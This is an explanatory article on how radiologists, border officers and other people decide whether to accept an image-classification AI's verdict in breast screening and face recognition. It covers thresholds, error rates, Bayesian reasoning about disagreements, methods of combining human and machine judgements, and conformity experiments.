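# When people accept an AI's judgement of an image: medical diagnosis and facial recognition

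## What the AI reports and what the person must decide

Image classification systems are programs that assign pictures to categories. They can classify a mammogram as showing signs of cancer or not, a skin lesion as suspicious or not, or two photographs as showing the same person or different people. Hospitals use them to help read scans. Border agencies, banks and police forces use facial recognition, which applies the same kind of technology to faces, to check or find out who somebody is. In most of these settings, a person such as a radiologist, border officer or detective looks at the program's answer and the picture, then decides whether to accept or overrule the answer.

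The AI and the person sometimes disagree. In British breast screening, two trained readers normally examine each mammogram, and a further reading, called arbitration, settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google, using past mammograms from two London centres, and had pairs of readers arbitrate. The readers decided against recalling 24 women even though the only boxes the system had drawn on their images marked a cancer or the spot where one later appeared. But they were often right to overrule the system. They also rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls that it had wrongly proposed for women without cancer.

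The other disagreement comes from a face-matching experiment. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Participants answered, then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. For one pair of different people, the researchers had set the system to display "same person". Participants who had correctly answered "different people" then saw that the system's answer differed from theirs, and they could no longer see the photographs to check.

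### From picture to score to answer

Both kinds of system reach a yes or no by computing a number and comparing it with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand.

Google's mammography system takes the four standard X-ray views of a screening visit. One component assesses the visit as a whole, a second draws boxes around suspicious spots, and a third combines their output to give every box a score. The highest box score becomes the score for the woman. If the boxes have scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ and the threshold is T, the rule is:

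recall if max(s₁, s₂, … sₙ) ≥ T

The readers in the study by Warren and colleagues never saw these scores. They saw the boxes that had passed the threshold, so a box that had barely passed looked the same as one that had passed by a wide margin.

To compare faces, the program first finds the face in each photograph and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then compares the two vectors to get a similarity score (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*). A score above the threshold means "same person", and a score below it means "different people". The network used in the experiment on faces had a threshold of 0.4. It gave the pair described above a score of 0.39, which is just low enough for a correct "different people", and it gave one pair that did show the same person 0.42. Hua and colleagues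 deliberately reversed the answers for pairs close to the threshold.

A similarity score is not a probability, although it is easily mistaken for one, and scores from different systems do not share a scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the results of several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 produced a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 produced a higher score, 0.562, but it was a failed match.

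The owner of the system sets the threshold as a matter of policy, and the choice can have large consequences. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, reported on a study in which the same mammography AI would have recalled 14% of women at one threshold and 41.8% at a lower one, while radiologists recalled 7.2%. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs raised the threshold for database searches after learning that wrong suggestions affected some groups more than others. The share of searches that yielded potential matches dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month.

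Even a well-chosen threshold can become wrong as conditions change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set thresholds for Google's system using older mammograms, then ran it silently alongside normal screening at two services in 2023 and 2024. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. X-ray equipment, patients and the readers' habits had all changed since the older mammograms were taken. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A radiologist who thought the system flagged too many women in those first two weeks would have been objecting to the threshold as much as to the software.

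### Matching two faces and searching a database

At a passport gate, the program compares two faces, and "different people" is always a possible result. This is called face matching, or one-to-one comparison. A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect needs a database search, or one-to-many comparison. The program compares the picture with every stored face and returns the most similar ones as a ranked candidate list.

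The settings of a facial recognition search determine how many candidates it returns and what score a candidate must reach. Many police systems set no minimum score and return a fixed number of candidates, such as the top eight. If the person in the picture is not in the database, the program still returns the eight most similar faces, all of which belong to the wrong people. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%. Avoiding a false match then depends on the person who reviews the list, and police in the United States have arrested innocent people after such reviews.

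The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, using a test database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the right person was in the database, and with no threshold the software ranked that person first 3,510 times (99.91%). With a threshold of 0.9 the figure fell to 91.9%, but the 3,914 searches in which the right person was absent returned no false candidates. A threshold strict enough to keep innocent people off the list therefore also lost about 280 correct identifications. Most of the photographs were good, and with blurred frames from a shop camera, avoiding false candidates would mean losing more correct identifications.

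### Counting errors

Two numbers describe how well a person or a machine performs on a yes-or-no question about images. Sensitivity is the share of true cases flagged, and specificity is the share of non-cases correctly left alone:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

For faces, a true case is a pair of images that show the same person. Engineers usually quote error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity. The false non-match rate is the share of true pairs missed, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs accepted. Lowering the threshold of a given system raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show this trade-off, and it is especially uninformative in screening, where a program that never flagged anyone would be right about more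 than 98% of women.

Those figures describe the machine, or the person, alone. Once a person has to respond to the machine's answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts the AI's answer | Person rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **AI's answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. In the arbitration study, the readers rejected 2,307 false alarms and accepted the other 817. They also rejected 93 correct recalls, including the 24 with a single well-placed finding. About 96% of their rejections were therefore right. But a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment are not equally serious, and counting right and wrong rejections can't establish how many unnecessary appointments would be as bad as one missed cancer.

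Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including what one can see for oneself. It can cause over-reliance, but so can poor eyesight or an ambiguous image. Conformity means giving the AI's answer where one would otherwise have given another, so agreeing with the AI is not always conformity. Some of the 817 women might have been recalled without any AI, because a human reader had independently seen the same suspicious spot. The experiment on faces avoids this ambiguity by having participants answer before they see the machine's answer.

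### How accurate people and machines are now

People are worse at judging unfamiliar faces than most of them would guess. Hua and colleagues put the average error rate at around 20% to 30% on standard tests under good laboratory conditions. Carragher and colleagues give a range of 10% to 30%, depending on the test. Individuals range from those who score almost perfectly every time to those who barely beat chance, and training tends not to help much. Working at a job that involves checking faces doesn't guarantee skill, though forensic facial examiners reliably outperform novices.

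The best algorithms exceed 99.9% accuracy on standard sets of high-quality images, and middling ones also do well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the NIST results of March 2026, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of true pairs at a threshold that lets through one false match in a million. The comparison with humans still seems fair even if laboratory tests for humans use harder pairs, because the research network that Hua and colleagues used got every pair in their two source tests right before they added errors to it.

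That advantage depends on the picture. Grother lists very poor image quality, long gaps between photographs, children and injury as the main remaining sources of error, and the algorithms still cannot tell identical twins apart. Very small images can also produce high scores for different people. Humans may still be better at recognising people they know well, telling twins and siblings apart, and ruling somebody out from a small feature, such as a mark that appears in only one of the photographs.

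There is no such gap in mammography. Kelly and colleagues' comparison covered 115,973 women, and there are two others. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported in August on a study of 42,100 women. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, from January 2026, used a set of images with a far higher proportion of cancers than would be found in routine screening.

| Source | One human reader: sensitivity / specificity | AI alone: sensitivity / specificity |
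|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 43.7% / 95.2% | 54.1% / 94.3% |
| Diagnostic Imaging, August 2025 | 46.9% / 97.7% | 48.6% / 97.8% |
| *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* | 84.3% / 84.5% | 83.6% / 71.5% |

The sensitivities in the first row are low because Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted every cancer found in that time, including those found at the next screening three years later. Many of these would have been invisible or nearly so on the original images. Counting only the cancers found at the original screening raises the AI's sensitivity to 91.3%, but this is no fairer a test, because human readers found all of those cancers by definition. In the MASAI trial, a large randomised trial of AI in screening, two human readers without AI reached a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%, according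 to the medical reference service epocrates. Differing definitions probably also explain much of the difference between these results and those of Kelly and colleagues.

The comparisons within each row are therefore more informative than those between rows. In one row the AI finds clearly more cancers at nearly the same specificity, in another it performs as well as a radiologist, and in the last it raises many more false alarms. A border officer who disagrees with a good algorithm about two clear photographs of strangers is probably wrong, but a radiologist has no comparable reason to defer to a good algorithm about a mammogram when they disagree.

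### Why a person in charge does not settle the matter

Public bodies often respond to worries about machine error by pointing out that a person checks the result. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* notes that a trained user and an investigating officer must both visually assess every potential match from the police database. This establishes who is responsible but does not show that the decision will be better, because both people are comparing unfamiliar faces, a task on which ordinary people make many errors.

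Some arithmetic makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a system gives the right answer to a same-or-different question in a share *a* of cases, and its user rejects a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones. The accuracy of the two together is:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

This is higher than *a*, the machine's accuracy alone, only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). In the experiment on faces, the system was right on 72 pairs and wrong on 6, so to improve on it participants had to be more than 12 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who caught three of the six errors but also overturned three of the 72 correct answers would do no better than the system alone. At 99.9% accuracy, the required ratio is 999. As the machine becomes more accurate, its supervisor has to be more discriminating but has fewer errors to practise on.

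Most people do not improve on an AI's accuracy when they supervise it. Carragher and colleagues reanalysed data from 101 people who matched faces correctly 76% of the time alone. With help from a system that was right 97.6% of the time, they reached 85%, much lower than the system would have scored unsupervised. In a second experiment, with a system that was 95% accurate, a few participants reached 100%, so useful supervision is possible.

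People should still have a role in judging images, because they and machines do not miss all the same things. When Kelly and colleagues simulated pairing one human reader with the AI, the pair detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had detected. People can gain from disagreeing with the AI if they can tell when to overrule it.

Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, named medical images and facial recognition as perhaps the most important uses of this sort of AI, and asked: "how will humans decide when to conform to an AI's judgement?" A system is in their "Goldilocks zone" when it persuades people exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. Requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't answer their question, because the human still has to decide when the machine is right.

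## How much weight the AI's answer deserves

Whether someone conforms too much or too little depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives that figure. It takes into account how accurate the person and the AI each are, how common the disease or impostors are, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the person and the machine disagree

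Take a two-way question, such as whether two photographs show the same person. If the answers differ, exactly one of them is right. Say that the machine is right in a share *a* of cases and the person, unaided, in a share *h*. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that the machine is just as likely to be wrong on a pair that the person gets right as on one that the person gets wrong. The machine is then right and the person wrong in a(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in (1 − a)h of them. So:

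P(machine right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system was right 92.3% of the time and participants on their own about 65% of the time:

0.923 × 0.35 / (0.923 × 0.35 + 0.077 × 0.65) ≈ 0.87

A participant who knew nothing else about the pair should therefore have switched to the system's answer, which would have been right 87% of the time. By the same reasoning, when the participant and the system agreed, the chance that they were right was about 96%.

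The calculation is easier in odds. The machine's odds of being right are 12 to 1 and the person's are a little under 2 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives about 6.5 to 1 in the machine's favour, which is 87% again. The person should keep their answer only if their odds of being right on this pair are better than the machine's.

If a person is less accurate than the system, and only their two answers and overall accuracies are known, the best policy is to take the system's answer every time, so human oversight contributes nothing. Participants averaged 78.9% with the system's help but would have scored 92.3% by copying it. To beat 92.3%, they would have needed some way to identify the disagreements in which the system was wrong.

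### Confidence in the single case

The obvious way is to consider how sure one is. Participants in the experiment marked each answer as a guess, as probable or as definite, and their accuracy rose with their confidence. Assuming that the machine is 92.3% accurate whatever the person feels, Bayes' rule gives the right-hand column:

| Person's confidence | Person right, unaided | Machine right if it disagrees |
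|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 90% |
| Probably | 63.2% | 87% |
| Definitely | 73.9% | 81% |

Even the "definite" answers were not accurate enough to justify overruling this system. Overruling it improves accuracy only for someone who is right more than 92.3% of the time when they feel that sure. Such people probably exist, since these figures are averages and some participants in the experiments by Carragher and colleagues were more accurate than the system helping them.

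The machine's accuracy also varies from case to case. Its wrong answers were all on borderline pairs, so seeing how close the scores were to the threshold would have given participants a reason to trust those answers less.

Confidence is also a better sign of accuracy in some people than in others. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a professional proficiency test given to forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living, and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural talent for faces. The two groups were about equally accurate, but 31.8% of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident statements that two different people were the same person, while the examiners made no errors of that kind. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, and super-recognisers almost never did. An examiner's strong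 conviction is therefore a better reason to overrule a machine than a super-recogniser's.

Even people whose confidence is perfectly accurate can be more likely wrong than right when a good machine disagrees with them. Suppose a border officer feels 90% sure, and is right in 90% of such cases, but the 92.3% machine disagrees. The officer's odds of being right were 9 to 1 and the machine's are 12 to 1, so the officer's chance of being right drops to 9/(9 + 12), or 43%. The officer was not overconfident, because the 90% is an average over all the cases in which the officer feels that sure, and the officer is right less often in the ones where a good machine disagrees.

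If the errors are not independent, the drop could be larger or smaller, and the two confidence levels alone are not enough to work it out. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning several parties' probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following whoever is surer, will in some situations do worse than even the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The proof assumes that everyone's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which someone assigns a 70% chance, 70% turn out to be true.

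This theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. The bad situations disappear if the errors are independent or if someone has records of how the person and the machine err together. The theorem also leaves one safe exception, in which the machine decides and the person steps in only when completely certain. This requires that the person is never wrong when certain, but in the experiment on faces, "definitely" answers were wrong about a quarter of the time.

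### Rare cancers and rare impostors

Half the pairs in that experiment showed the same person, and half showed two different people. In breast screening, nearly all the women are healthy, which makes the AI's flag much less likely to be right.

Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 5.4 of the 6 women with cancer, on average. It also flags 5% of the other 994, which is 49.7 women. The share of flags that are true is:

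5.4 / (5.4 + 49.7) ≈ 9.8%

So a system that gives the right answer for 95% of women is wrong for about nine in ten of the women it flags. It is far more reliable when it doesn't flag a woman, because only about one unflagged woman in 1,600 has cancer. The same problem arises at border checks. If one traveller in 1,000 were an impostor, and a passport gate stopped 99% of impostors and 1% of honest travellers, about 91% of the people it stopped would be honest.

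It does not follow that a radiologist should dismiss most flags. The flag has raised the chance of cancer from 0.6% to 9.8%, and what to do about a 9.8% chance depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, express the rule as a comparison of odds:

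act if P(disease) / P(no disease) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case

If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a radiologist should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above about 4.8%. The AI's flag alone is enough to put her chance above that threshold, so the radiologist should accept the flag even while believing that it is probably wrong.

Suppose a radiologist also looks at the image, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the AI and errors independent of the AI's. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the chance of cancer falls from 9.8% to about 1.1%, and dismissing the flag is reasonable. If the radiologist does see something, the chance rises to about 66%. Most of the value of a second opinion in screening comes from sorting flags this way, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the errors being independent.

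### When both miss the same cases

A radiologist and an AI usually look at the same picture, so both can miss a faint tumour behind dense tissue or mistake a harmless shadow for a tumour.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag merely repeats what the doctor has already seen, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation would greatly overestimate it.

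The effect on a two-way question is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of the machine's errors on which the person, unaided, would be right. The machine is wrong and the person right in (1 − a)c of cases, and the machine is right and the person wrong in (1 − h) − (1 − a)(1 − c). For a machine that is right 92.3% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time:

| Share of the machine's errors on which the person is right | Machine right when they disagree | Machine right when they agree |
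|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 65% (independent errors) | 87% | 96% |
| 45% | 90% | 94% |
| 0% | 100% | 89% |

In the bottom row, every disagreement is the person's mistake, so the supervisor is useless. The machine is even slightly more likely to be wrong when the two agree, because all its errors are in those cases. In the top row, the person is right about every pair the machine gets wrong, but is still at fault in 82% of disagreements because they get 35% of all pairs wrong. With a gap in accuracy this wide, no pattern of errors makes it sensible to overrule the machine by default.

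The 45% row is close to what happened in the experiment on faces. Hua and colleagues' figures for changed answers imply that participants were initially right on fewer than half of the pairs where the system's answer was wrong, compared with 65% of pairs overall. There were only six such pairs, all borderline for the real network, and people evidently found them hard too.

However, other evidence suggests that people and face recognition networks are often fooled by different strangers, which would help a person supervising a passport gate catch the system's errors. Towler and colleagues compared 177 people with ten networks and found that they tended to disagree about which pairs of different people looked most alike, with an average correlation of −0.19. For pairs of images of the same person, the correlation was +0.27. The test had only seven different-person pairs, so it can't show how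 often people and networks make the same errors in general.

With ordinary objects, people and AI do seem to find the same images hard. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted pictures of things like bears, boats and ovens with an AI's help. The AI was often wrong on the images people had little confidence about, so deferring to it when unsure would have been a poor strategy. People did much better than that, coming close to the score they would have had if an image counted as correct whenever either they or the AI got it right. They were judging familiar things, though, and learned the right answer after every image, which a border officer rarely does.

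The full Bayesian benchmark used by Agarwal and colleagues allows for shared evidence. In odds form it is:

odds of disease given both = odds given one's own reading × P(AI's output | disease, own reading) / P(AI's output | no disease, own reading)

The important part of the last two terms is "own reading", which means asking how surprising the AI's output would be to someone who has already seen what the radiologist has seen. Radiologists who leave it out count the same evidence twice, such as a shadow on the X-ray that influenced both their own reading and the AI's output. The radiologists in the study made this mistake, and they also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. Underweighting the AI wastes some of its help but, on its own, still leaves people better off than they would be without the AI, whereas double counting can leave them worse off.

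Amin and colleagues modelled when an AI's advice helps a person and when it does harm. In their model, the person and the AI each average some of the clues in a common pool, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the person ignores overlap, the advice helps when overlap is low. At medium overlap, a strong AI helps but a weak one makes the person less accurate. At high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the advised person. The model is purely theoretical, so its thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real clinic, but it explains how an AI with excellent test results could be of little use to a radiologist.

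A radiologist's judgement deserves more weight when it draws on something outside the image. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has had a persistent cough helps to tell pneumonia from cancer. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was given only the X-ray, and the radiologists' diagnoses improved when they also had the patient's clinical history.

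### When a pair can beat its better member

According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a human and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if their confidence tracks their accuracy and they make different errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) express these ideas as a formula in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*.

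Let H and M measure how well the person's and the machine's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to the noise in it, and let r be the correlation between the two. The squared strength of an ideal combination is:

human and machine: (H² + M² − 2r × H × M) / (1 − r²)

The strength of an ideal combination can never be lower than M², the machine's strength alone. The difference is (H − rM)² / (1 − r²), which is zero only if H equals rM. The same holds for the person. An ideal combination so almost always does better than either member alone, though sometimes only slightly, because it can give a weak judge as little weight as that judge deserves.

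Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test. They asked when a human and a machine beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, whose squared strengths are:

two humans: 2H² / (1 + rₕ)

two machines: 2M² / (1 + rₘ)

Here rₕ is the correlation between two humans and rₘ the correlation between two machines. The researchers estimated these correlations from 145 people and five image classifiers sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.7 between two humans and between two machines, but only about 0.4 between a human and a machine. A second judge of the other kind therefore adds more new information than one of the same kind, so a mixed pair can outperform a pair of the same kind even if one member is clearly weaker.

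If the person or the machine is much weaker than the other, it is better to add another judge of the stronger kind than to pair the two. With the correlations the researchers used for their predictions (0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for humans and 0.71 for machines), the formulas show that the mixed pair is better as long as the machine is no more than about 1.4 times as strong as the person, or the person no more than about 1.3 times as strong as the machine.

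Confidence also mattered in practice. On the most distorted images, combining people's answers with the machine's gave an accuracy of 74.8%. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without people's confidence ratings and to 70.1% without the machine's. An AI that shows only its verdict therefore leaves out information that can make the combined answer more accurate.

### Averaging judgements of faces

In these results a statistical model combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to defer to the AI. Face recognition researchers have tried an even simpler method, which they call fusion. They have the person and the algorithm rate each pair of faces separately, then average the two ratings.

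*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 57 forensic examiners on difficult pairs of face images. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best of four algorithms scored 0.96. When the researchers rescaled that algorithm's scores to match the human ratings and averaged them with one examiner's, the median rose to 1.0, higher than for two examiners averaged together. Averaging with the weakest algorithm, which was about as accurate as an untrained student, did not improve the examiners' accuracy.

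Towler and colleagues later found much the same in their proficiency test. Mixed groups of people and networks almost always beat groups of only people or only networks, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99.

Averaging gives both judges equal weight, so it can do harm when one is much worse. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) measured how large the gap can be before averaging stops helping. They paired each of 73 people, from students to examiners, with one algorithm on 84 pairs of faces. Averaging helped when the two AUCs were within 0.092 of each other. Someone at 0.855 could improve the results of an algorithm at 0.947, but most people further behind made them worse. Averaging only for people within that range, and using the algorithm alone in place of the others, gave a mean AUC of 0.969.

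The 0.092 figure may not hold in other settings, because the researchers found it on the same pairs they used to test it, and a second test gave a wider range. A rule that gave weaker judges less weight, as the ideal combination does, should be able to use people whom simple averaging has to exclude.

Combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's now adds little on clear photographs, because the best algorithms make so few errors. It can help more with poor images, and perhaps in medicine. Phillips and colleagues cite earlier work on more than 20,000 diagnoses from mammograms and skin lesions, in which combining doctors' independent judgements beat the best doctor only when the doctors were similarly accurate. A radiologist and a good mammography AI are often similarly accurate. But they read the same image, so they may miss the same cancers, and the more often they do, the less combining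 their judgements helps.

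## Whether people treat a machine's judgement like another person's

Most people who disagree with an AI decide quickly whether to believe it, without working out the odds that it is right. Allan and colleagues think they decide this in much the same way as they decide whether to believe another person. Psychologists have studied whether people believe one another since the 1930s, under the name of conformity.

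In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between conforming because others probably know better (informational influence) and conforming because disagreement is uncomfortable or disapproved of (normative influence). According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), normative influence is more likely when other people are watching, while informational influence may change what a person privately believes. A radiologist might accept an AI's flag because the system has a good record, which is informational influence, or to avoid having to justify overruling it, which is normative influence.

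In a classic 1937 experiment, Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but seemed to move in the dark, and nobody could tell how far. People's estimates drifted towards the average of their group, apparently because they took the others' guesses as clues (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022, *Social influences in the digital era*).

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants matched a line to one of three others after hearing six to eight actors give the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but the 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of these trials, and the average across 44 close replications was 25%, according to *The power of social influence*. The usual explanation is social pressure, but *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, points out that most of the answers were independent and that some participants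 may have doubted their eyes.

If people follow an AI for information, they would do so more when they are unsure and when the AI seems more accurate, whereas a norm would sometimes lead them to follow it even when they can see that it is wrong.

### Three experiments with household scenes

Allan and colleagues tested the informational account in three experiments with 296 volunteers. Participants studied pictures of household scenes, such as a kitchen or an open toolbox, some for 30 seconds and others for two minutes. They then answered 30 two-choice questions about each scene from memory, such as whether the kettle was black or grey. On most questions, the computer underlined one answer before they chose. About half the participants believed an image-recognition AI had picked that answer, and the rest believed another person had. In fact, the researchers had decided how often the underlined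 answers would be right.

To measure conformity, the researchers subtracted participants' accuracy after wrong suggestions from their accuracy after right ones. If people scored 80% after right suggestions and 55% after wrong ones, for example, the difference would be 25 percentage points. Because participants answered each question only once, this measures the average effect of the suggestions but can't show which answers the suggestions changed.

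The experiments differed in what participants learned about the source:

| What participants learned | How often the suggestions were right | Suggestions they followed more after the shorter viewing |
|---|---|---|
| The source's reputation: right in 6 or 8 cases out of 10 | 50% | Both sources', to a similar degree |
| A likelihood for each answer | 50%, whatever the stated likelihood | "Very likely" only |
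| A likelihood that matched real accuracy | 100%, 75% or 50% | "Very likely" and "likely" |

In the first experiment, people were more likely to follow the source with the better reputation, and this effect was the same for the AI and the person. They also followed suggestions more when they had seen the scene only briefly, but their weaker memory didn't make them rely on the more reputable source in particular. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people with weakened memories had conformed more only if they thought their human partner had studied the picture for longer than they had. Participants also judged the AI more reliable, relative to themselves, than the human partner, although both were right exactly half the time.

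The second experiment replaced reputations with three labels: "very likely" (nearly 100% accurate), "likely" (about 75%) and "as likely as not" (50%). People followed the two higher labels more than the lowest. After a short viewing, they relied more on "very likely" answers but not on the others. In the third experiment, the labels were accurate, and people with weaker memories relied more on "likely" answers too. The tendency to overrate the AI was weaker in the second experiment and absent in the third.

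The evidence does not fully support Allan and colleagues' conclusion that the AI in their third experiment was in its Goldilocks zone, where it persuades people as much as its accuracy warrants. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but the researchers compared conditions with each other and not with the ideal amount of conformity. For instance, every "very likely" answer in that experiment was right, so participants should ideally have followed all of them. The apparent improvement over the second experiment is also uncertain, because it rests largely on an effect that was statistically significant in one group of people but not in another.

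In the first two experiments, a source that was right half the time became more persuasive when the researchers gave it a better reputation or called its answers "very likely". People were responding to claims about accuracy. This is worrying because a hospital or police force that buys an AI system often has little more than the seller's claims to pass on to its staff.

The evidence that people treat an AI like a person is stronger, since reputation and likelihood had similar effects for both in all three experiments. But in one analysis of the third experiment, viewing time affected conformity to the person more than conformity to the AI. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed modest differences. The volunteers were aged 16 to 39, with an average of about 20, and none judged a medical image or a face. They answered from memory, whereas a radiologist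 can look at the mammogram again.

### Following an AI that is plainly wrong

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small online tasks for pay, classified simple images with recommendations from an AI. Unlike someone who can't remember what they saw, these workers had no good reason to rely on a suggestion, because they could do the tasks perfectly without help. Yet a substantial share of them followed recommendations that were wrong.

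In 2023, Liel and Zalmanson presented an earlier version of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, which covered three studies and 1,085 people. Online crd-workers followed wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and they were more likely to follow an AI than a human who gave identical recommendations. The top of that range is close to the average in replications of Asch's experiment, although participants in those replications faced a roomful of people.

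Uncertainty about the images can't easily explain this, so the researchers proposed normative pressure. They measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the over-reliance was due to that discomfort. Discomfort accounted for part of it. Misplaced confidence in the AI and a wish to save effort could account for some of the rest.

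Liel and Zalmanson trace the social pressure people can feel from a program to the legitimacy that algorithms have in workplaces and in society. On this view, a worker who contradicts the AI is also contradicting the employer who supplied it. Crowd-workers have a practical reason to care, because employers can refuse to hire people whose earlier work has a poor approval rate. For example, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% for an experiment on AI advice.

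However, discomfort about disagreeing with the AI could also come from informational influence, since a worker who suspects that the AI has detected something they missed would feel uneasy. The mediation analysis can't fully separate this from normative pressure.

Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-world effects, so they seem to have conformed partly to avoid discomfort when little depended on the answer. This is mildly reassuring about hospitals and police stations, but only for easy images. People who badly want to be right will trust their own eyes when the answer is obvious, but they could just as well rely on the AI when judging a faint shadow on a mammogram.

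### Whether to respond, and how far to move

Allan and colleagues found that people responded to an AI much as they did to a person, while the crowd-workers followed the AI more. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) propose a model that helps explain such differences, in which people first decide whether to use a piece of advice and then how far to move towards it.

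They tested the model on four tasks, with between 94 and 147 Americans on each. Participants answered by placing a slider between "definitely" one answer and "definitely" the other. After seeing advice that they were told was 80% accurate, they could move the slider. The advice came from the average answers of 25 to 50 earlier participants, with some random changes. Half the participants saw the advice labelled as an AI's and half as other people's.

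The researchers measured how far people moved with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale, sees advice of 80 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

The label affected how often people moved the slider:

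| Task | Which source most participants thought would do better | Answers changed, AI label | Answers changed, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | AI (66.7%) | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Identify a city from a photograph | AI (65.2%) | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Guess a person's income | AI (67.3%) | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Spot sarcasm in an online comment | People (79.4%) | 34.0% | 39.8% |

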